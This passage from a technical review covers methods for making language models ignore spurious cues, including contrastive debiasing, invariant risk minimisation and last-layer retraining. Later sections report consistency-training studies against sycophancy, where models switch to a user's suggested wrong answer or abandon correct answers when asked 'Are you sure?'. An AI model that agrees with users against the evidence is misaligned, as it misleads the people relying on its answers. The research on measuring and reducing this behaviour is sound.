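Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, use known attributes in a contrastive loss. They want predictions not to depend on attributes of the author, such as race or gender. Their total loss is

L = αL_class + β(L_label − L_attribute)

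L_label rewards similar representations for texts with the same task label. L_attribute is subtracted, so it rewards dissimilar representations for texts with the same attribute. If two texts share both label and attribute, the first term pulls them together and the second pushes them apart. Both terms pull together texts that share only the label and push apart texts that share only the attribute. The effects are therefore strongest on pairs like A and B or A and C.

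They tested this on tweets by predicting whether the mood was happy or sad. In training, 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 per cent of the sad ones in Standard American English. The test set was balanced. Accuracy rose from 72.1 per cent with ordinary training to 75.8 per cent, and the gap between the dialects in the share of correct predictions, combined over both moods, fell from 40.2 to 13.9 points. The accuracy of a linear probe for dialect fell from 85.8 to 55.8 per cent, close to chance.

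That is a much larger fall than DCT's, but the task was easier. The attribute was known, a fifth of the tweets were counterexamples, and the researchers trained only two small layers on top of a fixed encoder. They also had less success with many labels. The gap between men and women did not shrink when they predicted 28 professions from short biographies, but it fell from 16.7 to 4.9 points when they used only nurses and surgeons. Shen and colleagues suggest that many classes are harder to separate. This would be a serious obstacle in MultiWOZ, where train numbers alone account for more than 2,000 labels, many of which may have no example without the usual phrases.

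### What the training data have to supply

These pairs use texts as people wrote them, so no hotel request gets cut down to "I am cheap hotel". Nobody has to list the suspicious phrases either. But the method can only use counterexamples already in the training data. Every SNLI example with "nobody is" is a contradiction, so the method can't find a negative with this phrase and a different label, although an editor could write one.

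DCT takes its positives from the same kind of mistakes that product of experts learns from, and Sanh and colleagues found that product of experts does worse when counterexamples are scarce. They began each of 20,000 MultiNLI hypotheses with a code that indicated the correct label with a chosen probability, and made the code random in the test data. Product of experts protected the main model better than ordinary training when most codes were correct. As the probability approached 1, however, the main model's accuracy dropped too, because the small model made hardly any mistakes for it to learn from.

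Those mistakes may also be errors in the labels. Sanh and colleagues found that their small model's confident mistakes fall in a region of the data known to contain many mislabelled examples. Suppose the examples with negation in a dataset include 10,000 contradictions and 500 genuine entailments. If annotators mislabelled 2 per cent of the contradictions as entailments, 200 of the 700 apparent counterexamples would be false, and each would pull a contradiction towards the entailments.

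Contrastive training can tolerate some false counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where 99.5 per cent of the training images had the usual colour for their class. Replacing 1 per cent of the true colour labels at random created more false counterexamples than there were real ones, but worst-group accuracy fell only from 80.6 to 76.5 per cent. With 25 per cent replaced, it fell to 53.2 per cent, though Just Train Twice did worse, at 43.6 per cent.

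The bias-only model must also have learned the cue and not the task. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97 per cent on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads, but only 3 per cent on those where overlap gives the right answer and 28 per cent on MultiNLI, which is below chance. At that size, the bias-only model had learned much of what the main model needed, and product of experts discouraged the main model from learning it again. In DCT, a bias-only model that had learned to handle negation would select negatives that resemble the anchor in meaning, and its confident mistakes would just be difficult or mislabelled examples. If it missed a cue, the selection would do nothing to counter that cue.

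Counterexamples can also help without a contrastive loss. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) blends the representation of a typical example with that of a counterexample from the same class. It reports that this makes cues less present in the representations and handles noisy training data better than existing methods. This method, too, depends on identifying the counterexamples first.

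## Does the cue leave the representation, and does that protect against distribution shift?

Yang and colleagues hope that contrastive pre-training will make BERT drop the suspect phrases, keep the rest of the request and therefore perform better when requests change. A low contrastive loss does not guarantee any of this. An encoder can match pairs while losing information that a later task needs, and a model can become much more robust while its representation still contains the cue.

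### An encoder can match pairs and still lose features

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that, with unlimited negatives, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while suppressing any given feature. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if its vectors have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes.

In their setting, each input has several independent features, such as colour and shape, and both members of a pair share all of them. Each feature can fill the encoder's whole output space by itself. An encoder that records only colour therefore minimises the loss, because it gives both members of a pair the same vector and spreads the inputs evenly. So does an encoder that records only shape. The content and style theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the encoder has as many outputs as there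 are content variables. BERT outputs a vector of 768 numbers, but it has to distinguish each positive from at most 31 negatives, so it too may need only a few features.

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture. They then trained linear classifiers to predict each feature from the encoders' vectors. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. In a second experiment, they pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and compared seven encoders. Those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better but the objects in the photographs worse. The same problem could affect the dialogue method, because Yang and colleagues fine-tune the version of BERT with the lowest validation loss. That version may be best at matching requests without being best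 at representing what users want.

Making the matching task harder changed which features the encoders learned. With a lower temperature or more similar negatives, they represented shape and texture better, but colour worse. A second theorem helps explain this trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. Very similar negatives share the features that the encoder already uses, so it has to learn others and may lose the original ones. In a batch where every user wants a moderately priced hotel, recording the hotel or the price does not help BERT lower the loss.

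The theorem also suggests a way to suppress a phrase without deleting it. Developers could build some batches entirely from requests that begin with "I need to" and others entirely from requests that don't. The phrase would then never help to identify the positive. However, the theorem assumes that features are independent, and a spurious cue is correlated with particular content.

### Implicit feature modification

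To make encoders use more features without this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification. They imagine an adversary that can move each positive and negative vector by a distance of up to ε to make matching as hard as possible. Its best strategy is to move the positive directly away from the anchor and the negatives towards it. For an anchor whose similarity is s⁺ to the positive and sⱼ to negative j, the loss becomes

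ℓ_ε = −log [exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / (exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + ε)/τ))]

Training minimizes the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The formula only adjusts similarities the encoder has already produced, so the method needs no extra computation to search for the hardest changes.

In the earlier example with the moderately priced hotel, the positive had a similarity of 0.8, the negatives had 0.6 and 0.2, and the temperature was 0.1. If ε is 0.1, the positive's similarity falls to 0.7 and the negatives' rise to 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of the positive falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.70. This is equivalent to counting every negative exp(2ε/τ) times, or about 7.4 times here. Training therefore still pushes the encoder to learn further differences between the requests after it has learned one that usually identifies the positive.

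On the artificial images, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class photograph dataset rose from 80.4 to at most 81.1 per cent. On lung scans, R² for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some of the other improvements were not statistically significant.

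These experiments did not include text, and the method does not distinguish useful features from spurious cues. It might help preserve the content of a request, but it could also strengthen BERT's representation of any cue the developers fail to delete.

### What the neighbouring words reveal

Deleting a phrase may leave other words that predict it. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 requests contain "I need to" and that "find" follows it in 200 of them. "Find" also appears in 75 of the other 750 requests. After the phrase is deleted, anyone who guesses that a request with "find" originally contained "I need to" will be right 73 per cent of the time.

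The remaining word can also act as a substitute for the cue. In the invented data used earlier to compare phrase rankings, "Cambridge" is the correct entity in 60 per cent of requests with "I need to" and 20 per cent of those without it. If "find" is connected with the entity only through "I need to", "Cambridge" is correct in 49 per cent of requests with "find" and 23 per cent of those without it. Even if BERT gave every request the same vector with and without "I need to", the classification layer could still learn to predict "Cambridge" from "find".

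Some cues have many such substitutes. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies, with gender as the spurious cue. The classifiers did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names, pronouns and other expressions, so deleting only the pronouns would still leave the names.

### More robust models with more readable cues

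Mendelson and Belinkov examined whether models that rely less on a cue also contain less information about it. They compared models trained with product of experts, confidence regularization and debiased focal loss. They measured how easily a probe learned to detect the cue by the number of bits needed to encode the labels. For each combination of cue and dataset, they calculated the correlation between this measure and the improvement in accuracy on difficult test data across the debiased models.

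| Cue | SNLI | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis or claim | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| All hypothesis words occur in the premise | 0.75 | 0.36 | Not tested |
| Hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise | 0.67 | 0.63 | Not tested |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, so the more robust models generally had more readable cues. But each correlation comes from only six to eight models, so it would have to exceed roughly 0.71 to 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none does.

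Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning provide stronger evidence. With BERT's representations before fine-tuning, the probe's answers for the subsequence cue in MultiNLI took 53 per cent of the bits they would take without a probe. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 31 per cent, and the eight debiased models reduced it to between 21 and 26 per cent. All eight also scored higher on the HANS examples where the cue misleads, at 13.2 to 57.6 per cent, against 6.5 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

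Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of one method, debiased focal loss. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that a bias-only model gives to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the weight is 0.1 when γ is 1 and 0.0001 when γ is 4. As they raised γ from 1 to 4, the overlap and subsequence cues became easier to detect in the main model's representations.

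One possible explanation is that a model needs to encode a cue to handle it correctly. To learn that "not" sometimes occurs in an entailment, it must encode the word and relate it to the rest of the sentence. Mendelson and Belinkov similarly suggest that cues that are easier to extract from a representation need not be harmful, since their negation probe does not measure the finer meaning of negation. They also tested nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and length. Debiasing changed these little on average, so the representations had not become richer in every respect.

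A model can become more robust without the cue becoming easier to detect in its representation. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on misleading overlap examples from 48.4 to 62.0 per cent while making overlap slightly harder to detect. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* also found that DCT made cues harder to detect. In some of Mendelson and Belinkov's MultiNLI models, negation was easier to detect, but the models did no better on difficult examples.

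Complete removal would also be an unusually demanding goal, because even an untrained network passes on some information about which words are in a text. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe detected the subsequence cue with 65 per cent accuracy in a BERT model with random parameters, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Changing only the last layer

A classifier can ignore information that its encoder provides. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method by Kirichenko and colleagues that relies on this. Deep feature reweighting, also known as last-layer retraining, works as follows:

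1. Train a model in the ordinary way on data that contain a spurious cue.
2. Assemble a balanced set with equal numbers of examples for every combination of label and cue.
3. Freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer on this set.

Retraining only the last layer assumes that the encoder has learned the useful features despite the cue, and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the original training data. According to Delzer and Bender, this was enough to match leading methods such as group DRO. Since the encoder does not change, a probe can detect the cue just as well after retraining as before.

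Grunenwald and colleagues provide similar evidence for text. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In one experiment with book reviews, they inserted words that predicted the label in training and predicted the opposite label in the test data. Ordinary training scored 11.7 per cent on the test data, and invariant risk minimisation scored 67.2. Both used the same representations, so the difference came from how the linear layer weighted them.

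Last-layer retraining works less well when counterexamples are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on nine image datasets, eight of which had 800 training images and only eight images in each minority group. In one dataset, the task was to recognize smiling and the cue was the strength of a watermark. For each dataset, they averaged the accuracies for every combination of label and cue. The table shows the mean of these averages over all nine datasets, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them.

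| Method | How it corrects the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on balanced training images | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole network with more weight on difficult groups | 71.3 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction associated with the cue from the vectors | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalizes the model for reacting to that direction | 78.9 |
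| CFKD | Retrains the last layer with added counterfactual images | 84.1 |

Deep feature reweighting, which scored lowest, and CFKD, which scored highest, both retrain only the last layer, but they use very different data. On eight of the datasets, deep feature reweighting had 32 images, all taken from the original training data. It gained most on the ninth, where it had 372. CFKD generates altered images that change the model's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label. CFKD's success suggests that the encoders already contained much of the information needed to ignore the cue.

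Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had help from a teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful. On one dataset of tissue images, CFKD brought no improvement, while deep feature reweighting raised accuracy from 75.4 to 81.8 per cent.

P-ClArC, which removes the cue's direction from the representation, did worse on average than RR-ClArC, which discourages the model from using that direction. Delzer and Bender explain that removing a direction can also damage useful features that are not at right angles to it. A cue can therefore stay in the representation without harm, as long as the classification layer does not use it.

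The dialogue method does not meet this condition, because fine-tuning on complete conversations rewards the classification layer for using any suspect phrase that BERT still encodes. Retraining on balanced data would avoid this, but it requires enough examples of each entity both with and without the phrases. Contrastive pre-training does not need those examples, so it depends more on the encoder removing the cue.

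### A case where ignoring a cue helps, and one where it hurts

Veitch and colleagues' example of "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" can illustrate both. Suppose a sentiment classifier learns from reviews in a city with good Mexican restaurants and poor Indian ones. The cuisine predicts the correct sentiment in 90 per cent of reviews, and the remaining words predict it in 80 per cent. Suppose also that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that the mistakes made using the cuisine are independent of those made using the remaining words.

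When the cuisine and the other words in a review point to different sentiments, the cuisine is right more than twice as often. The classifier with the lowest training error therefore always follows the cuisine and scores 90 per cent. In a city where both cuisines are equally popular, it scores 50 per cent. A classifier with counterfactual invariance to cuisine scores 80 per cent in both cities. Ignoring the cuisine lowers accuracy by 10 points on data like the training data, but raises it once the cuisine predicts the sentiment in fewer than 80 per cent of reviews.

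This threshold depends on how well the rest of the text predicts the label. If the remaining words predicted it correctly only 55 per cent of the time, ignoring the cuisine would help only after the cuisine's reliability had fallen below 55 per cent. The dialogue results show the same kind of trade-off, with higher scores on altered requests and lower scores on ordinary ones.

Now suppose the two phrases are restaurant requests. A user who wants Mexican food needs a different recommendation from one who wants Indian food, but counterfactual invariance to cuisine forces the system to give both the same answer. If the requests are equally common, the system can be right at most half the time. Cuisine matters to a user's choice of restaurant however often each request occurs.

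Invariance to the cue should therefore help when the link between cue and label changes, the correct answer does not depend on the cue, and the rest of the text has enough information to replace it. The correct answer probably does not depend on "I need to", but it does depend on "in the centre".

### Three ways in which a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues, using terminology from Veitch and colleagues, distinguish three mechanisms that can link a cue to a label. Their nine set-ups combined each mechanism with book reviews, news articles and film plots. For each mechanism, the table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when invariant risk minimisation replaced ordinary training.

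| Mechanism | How the link arises | Ordinary data | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | The label determines which extra word appears in the text | −2.2 to −5.6 | +38.1 to +58.1 |
| Confounding | A hidden factor affects both the label and the extra word | −2.2 to −11.7 | +6.9 to +45.5 |
| Selection bias | The data include mostly texts in which cue and label agree, such as long descriptions of romances | −4.5 to −7.8 | +8.0 to +49.2 |

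In a mixture of ordinary and reversed data, the gains would outweigh the losses once the reversed share passed a threshold of about 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the set-up.

The training data must come from at least two sources, or environments, in which the cue has different strengths. Invariant risk minimisation then minimizes

Σₑ [Lₑ(f) + λ(∂Lₑ(w·f)/∂w)²], evaluated at w = 1

where Lₑ is the loss in environment e, f gives the model's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the scores by a slightly larger or smaller number would reduce the loss in that environment. A feature with a stable link to the label needs no such adjustment.

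Suppose a cue agrees with the label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. A model that uses only the cue gets its lowest combined loss by giving the indicated label a probability of 0.8, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The combined loss is 1.00, and with λ at 100 the penalty adds 3.84, for a total of 4.84. A model that ignores the cue and gives both labels a probability of one half has a combined loss of 1.39 and no penalty, so training favours it.

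If the cue has the same strength in both environments, the method does no better than ordinary training. It also fails when the hidden factor's effect on the label changes, because then even the relationship the model should learn is unstable. To use the method on MultiWOZ, developers would have to find groups of conversations in which "I need to" predicts "Cambridge" to different degrees.

A change in how common each label is can cause another problem. Suppose a review contains words that are four times as likely in positive reviews as in negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, this one has an 80 per cent chance of being positive. If only 10 per cent of reviews are positive, the chance falls to 31 per cent. The best prediction changes from positive to negative, even though the words are still four times as likely in positive reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportions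 of the labels constant, so their results do not show that the method can handle such a change.

Models also rely more on cues when the correct signal is weak. In the book reviews with label-generated words, ordinary training scored 41.2 per cent on reversed data when all the training labels were correct and 6.1 per cent when a quarter were wrong. Invariant risk minimisation scored about 67 per cent in both cases. The correct signal may also be weak in MultiWOZ, since the recorded choice among suitable hotels is partly arbitrary.

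The experiment with biographies uses a naturally occurring cue, the association between gender and profession. The researchers chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and strengthened this association in the training data. They also mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to make gender a more useful cue. When they reversed the association, classifiers averaged 43 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 79 per cent with invariant risk minimisation. The improvement was larger for professions with similar biographies, where the text gives less other evidence of profession. Even so, invariant risk minimisation reached only 47 per cent accuracy for attorneys and paralegals.

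Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder to isolate the effect of the training objective. They warn that a fully fine-tuned model may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust. Their results are therefore more direct evidence for invariance in the classifier than for changing BERT's representation.

### How much should a model ignore?

A cue may carry some useful information without determining the answer. To test this, Grunenwald and colleagues placed actors' names in 5 per cent of the film reviews they used for training. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The next table shows accuracy in per cent with ordinary training and with a strong invariance penalty.

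| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name suggests the opposite sentiment | 57.4 | 67.1 |

The penalty made the classifier less sensitive to the names, but lowered accuracy on the original reviews by more than four points. Among reviews with an inserted name, it would raise accuracy only if at least about 60 per cent of the names were misleading. A penalty one tenth as strong raised average accuracy over all three kinds of test review from 73.9 to 74.5 per cent, but left most of the sensitivity to the names.

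The average effect of a cue can also hide overcorrection. With the strong penalty, misleading names reduced accuracy by 4.9 points on average, but this combined a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews with a 5.1-point gain on positive ones. The classifier had begun to treat Adam Sandler's name as a sign of praise, at least in positive reviews. Researchers who test whether a dialogue system ignores "I need to" should likewise measure the effect separately for different entities.

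Choosing the right strength requires test data in which the cue sometimes misleads, and such data may be scarce. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each minority group had only two validation images, so one of them could change the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. They also tried to identify the groups automatically from the image regions that influenced the model, but could not obtain good enough labels for four of the nine datasets. Ordinary validation accuracy was no substitute for group accuracy. On one dataset, where the cue was background brightness, the uncorrected model scored 97.5 per cent on validation images but only 51.1 per cent on a balanced test set.

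## Can the same pairs be used without a contrastive loss, as in today's language models?

A pair of texts with and without a cue defines what a model should ignore, and developers can make the model ignore it in several ways. InfoNCE relies on negatives to prevent collapse. Other methods need no negatives and use similar pairs to make a model's predictions or internal activations match, to replace training texts, or to average predictions once the model is in use.

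Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, give the matching methods a common form:

L = E[d(f(x), f(x′))]

Here x is the text with the cue, x′ is the text without it, f is whatever the method compares, and d measures the difference. A model could minimize this loss by producing the same output for every text, so each method needs something else to prevent that. In the table, p₀ and h₀ are the predictions and activations of the model before this training.

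| Use of the pair | Objective | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Match two predictions | −log p(y ∣ x) + λ d(p(x), p(x′)) | The correct label y |
| Match an earlier answer | −log p(a ∣ x), with a drawn from p₀(· ∣ x′) | The answer a is fixed |
| Match activations | ‖h(x) − h₀(x′)‖² | The target h₀(x′) is fixed |
| Replace training texts | −log p(y ∣ x′) | The correct label y |
| Average at test time | Σ wₛ p(xₛ), over versions xₛ of the text | The model is not trained further |

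### Matching predictions during fine-tuning

Divergence-based regularization (DBR) matches the predictions of a BERT classifier. Li and colleagues first fine-tune an ordinary BERT model and estimate how much each word contributes to the probability of the correct label. They then mask the three words that contribute most and train a second BERT model with the first loss in the table, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence for d. Yang and colleagues used the same divergence to rank phrases.

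Suppose the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for the full text, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the masked text. The divergence is 0.10. Training can reduce it by making the model more confident without the masked words or less confident with them. A model that always gave each label a probability of one third would have a divergence of zero, but its classification loss would be 1.10.

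The three words may determine the label, as "excellent" does in a favourable review. Li and colleagues therefore mask them in only some of the examples, which they call soft masking. A small network predicts the label from BERT's vectors for the three words, and the more confident the prediction, the more likely they are to mask the words. This does not fully solve the problem, because the network can also make a confident prediction from "excellent" alone.

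The table gives accuracy in per cent. PAWS contains pairs of questions with many words in common, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. Its training data are question pairs from Quora.

| Test data | BERT | DBR, always masking | DBR, soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| Difficult MultiNLI examples | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
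| FEVER | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER symmetric, version 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER symmetric, version 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| Quora questions | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

With soft masking, DBR gained 1.8 to 8.3 points out-of-distribution and lost at most 0.3 points in-distribution. Li and colleagues write that it outperforms all the other debiasing methods on HANS, but their table lists one that scored higher, at 68.7. On PAWS, DBR got more than half of the pairs wrong.

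On HANS and the two symmetric sets, the contrastive method DCT improved on its own BERT baseline by 0.9 to 2.6 points more than DBR did. But DCT also uses different pairs, so the loss may not be the cause of the difference. DBR does show that a model can become more robust on these tests without any negative examples.

### Replacing the training texts

Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, had earlier left the loss alone and changed the data. Their program works as follows:

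1. Compute a vector for each text from the positions of its words and from how distinctive each word is, meaning common in that text but rare in others.
2. Find the texts whose vectors differ most from those of texts with another label.
3. Ask GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite each of these texts several times while keeping its label, then ask it again whether the label still fits.
4. Replace the original with the rewrite that differs least from texts with another label, and repeat the procedure.

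In a sample of 500 FEVER claims, this reduced occurrences of "no" and "not" by about 36 per cent, though the program was not given negation as a cue. BERT's accuracy on an adversarial FEVER test set rose from 64.10 to 66.66 per cent. For models trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy rose from 70.15 to 74.10 per cent and RoBERTa's from 85.35 to 86.50. The error ranges overlap in all three comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than for DBR.

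The method weakens the cue's link to the label, so the classifier is less likely to learn to use the cue during fine-tuning. The classifier never receives the original and the rewrite together, so it isn't trained to treat them alike. In the dialogue system, fine-tuning on the shortened conversations would likewise keep BERT from relearning the deleted phrases as cues, but it would also give BERT no labelled examples containing those phrases, which users will keep writing.

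### Consistency training in large language models

Large language models can also follow cues in the prompt. If a user writes "I think the answer is B", a model may choose B even though it would have answered correctly without the remark. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. Consistency training pairs the prompt with a version that lacks the remark and trains the model to respond to both the same way.

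*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that matches answers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about 10,000 questions without any cue and recorded its answers, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They then added a remark suggesting a randomly chosen option to each question and fine-tuned the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The method needs neither negatives nor correct labels. It also avoids the broken sentences that deletion can produce, because the cue is added to an intact question.

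They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. When the cue was a suggested answer, this difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points after training, on kinds of question that were not in the training data. When users asked "Are you sure?", the model changed a correct answer 50 per cent of the time before training and 17 per cent afterwards.

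Chua and colleagues also trained a control model on the same kind of recorded answers without adding any cues. Its excess rate of choosing suggested answers fell from 23 to 16 points, about a third of the full method's improvement. Further training on a model's own answers can therefore reduce sycophancy even if no pair contains a cue. The dialogue experiments have no equivalent control trained on unedited copies.

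The training also helped with cues it had not included. Across eight other kinds, including "Are you sure?" and misleading examples in the prompt, the average excess fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. When the training used only one wording of the suggested answer, the improvement on these cues was about half as large. This gives some hope that deleting varied phrases from dialogue requests would also teach BERT to ignore others, but the two kinds of cue work differently. A user's opinion can favour any option, so the model has to learn to disregard that type of remark, whereas "I need to" always favours the same entities.

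### Matching outputs or activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared answer matching with activation matching at Google DeepMind. In a language model, each layer adds to a running vector for every token. Activation matching trains the model so that its vectors on the prompt with the cue resemble those the original model computed on the clean prompt. The loss averages the squared distance between them over all layers, but only over the tokens in the shared ending of the two prompts, because matching at every position had made training unstable.

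Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the prompt with the cue. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided sycophancy when a user suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Before training | Answer matching | Activation matching | DPO |
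|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

The error ranges are about one point either way. Activation matching was clearly better on the two Gemma 2 models, answer matching was clearly better on Gemini, and there was no clear difference on the other two models. Neither method changed accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by more than 2.5 points.

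The two methods changed the models in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match answers, its activations for the two prompts moved farther apart. A model can therefore learn to ignore a cue in its answers while its internal response to the cue grows. Activation matching barely reduced the answer-matching loss.

An invariant representation can still be effective against sycophancy. Before any training, Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on the prompt with the cue, but replaced its activations at every layer and position with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent after it was trained to match activations. The gap suggests that this training made the activations only partly invariant.

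Gautam and colleagues found a larger advantage for matching inside the model. They compared how each attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens influence the current one, distributes its weight over the tokens of the two prompts. Averaged over five models, matching these weights reduced the cues' effect on answers to about 2 per cent of its original size. Matching activations in another part of each layer reduced it to 19 per cent. Both methods did substantially better than matching answers. Irpan and colleagues found no consistently better method, so the ranking probably depends on the models and training settings.

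### A comparison with a rejected answer

DPO comes closest to testing whether negatives help when the pairs stay the same. It uses the same prompts as answer matching, and the rejected answer acts as a kind of negative. DPO did much better than answer matching on the smallest model but worse on the other four. It left Gemini 13 points more sycophantic than before training, possibly because Gemini usually resisted the cue already, so the rejected answer was often just as good as the preferred one.

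This says little about InfoNCE, whose negatives are other texts and not other answers to the same prompt. None of the experiments described here compares InfoNCE with a matching loss on identical pairs. For the dialogue system, one could replace InfoNCE with

‖R(x) − R₀(x′)‖²

where R₀ is BERT before contrastive pre-training, x the full request and x′ its debiased version. This loss would avoid the problem of negatives that nearly copy the anchor. But it would also tie BERT to its original vectors, whereas InfoNCE can improve sentence vectors even when both copies are complete. If InfoNCE did better, the reason might be these improved vectors and not a stronger invariance to the phrases.

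### Does the model learn when to ignore the cue?

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests whether a trained model still benefits from correct suggestions. It compares answer matching, activation matching, attention matching and rate matching on the same data. Rate matching, which comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

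Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always with the suggestion before the question. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. On questions that the models got wrong without help, the drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged only from −2 to +7 percentage points. Using the correct labels to choose better target answers mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of suggestion and did not solve this problem.

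Contrastive pre-training should have the same limitation, because its pairs also don't show when a deleted phrase matters. But Gupta and colleagues did not test a contrastive loss, so the size of the effect could differ.

The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. When the suggestion came first, each method removed 80 to 100 per cent of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions in one test. When it came after the answer options, activation and attention matching removed only 14 to 28 per cent. Training answer matching with suggestions in four places made it work at the end of the prompt too, but halved its effect at the beginning on Llama. Phrase deletion could have a similar weakness if a phrase nearly always comes at the start of the training requests but users also write it later in a message.

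To find out whether the models had lost the mechanism behind sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues took a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer and reset them to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors caused by the cues, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 per cent. The models therefore still used the cue's path, much as probes can still detect cues in encoders that have become more robust.

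They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated, harmless instructions. The models followed cues more often afterwards, but so did models that had received no consistency training. For Gemma, the extra increase in the consistency-trained models was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only mildly encouraging for the dialogue method, because the harmless instructions, unlike MultiWOZ, contained little that would teach the models the cue again.

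Consistency training can also reinforce a model's faults, because it trains the model on its own answers. According to Gupta and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Contrastive pre-training has no target answers to copy, so it avoids this risk.

### Averaging predictions at test time

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and edit its inputs. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, describe a method for cues whose possible values are known. If the task is to predict whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and gender is the cue, another language model writes a version about a man and one about a woman. The classifier reads both, and the method averages its predictions:

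f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) p(xₛ)

where xₛ is the version with cue value s, p(xₛ) the predicted probability of "attorney", and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the weights don't depend on the original gender, neither does the result.

The best weights follow from a basic rule of probability. Let c be the content of the biography that bears on the occupation. If the link between gender and occupation can change arbitrarily but everything else stays the same, the best prediction that does not depend on this link is the probability of "attorney" given c alone. That probability is

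P(attorney ∣ c) = Σₛ P(s ∣ c) P(attorney ∣ c, s)

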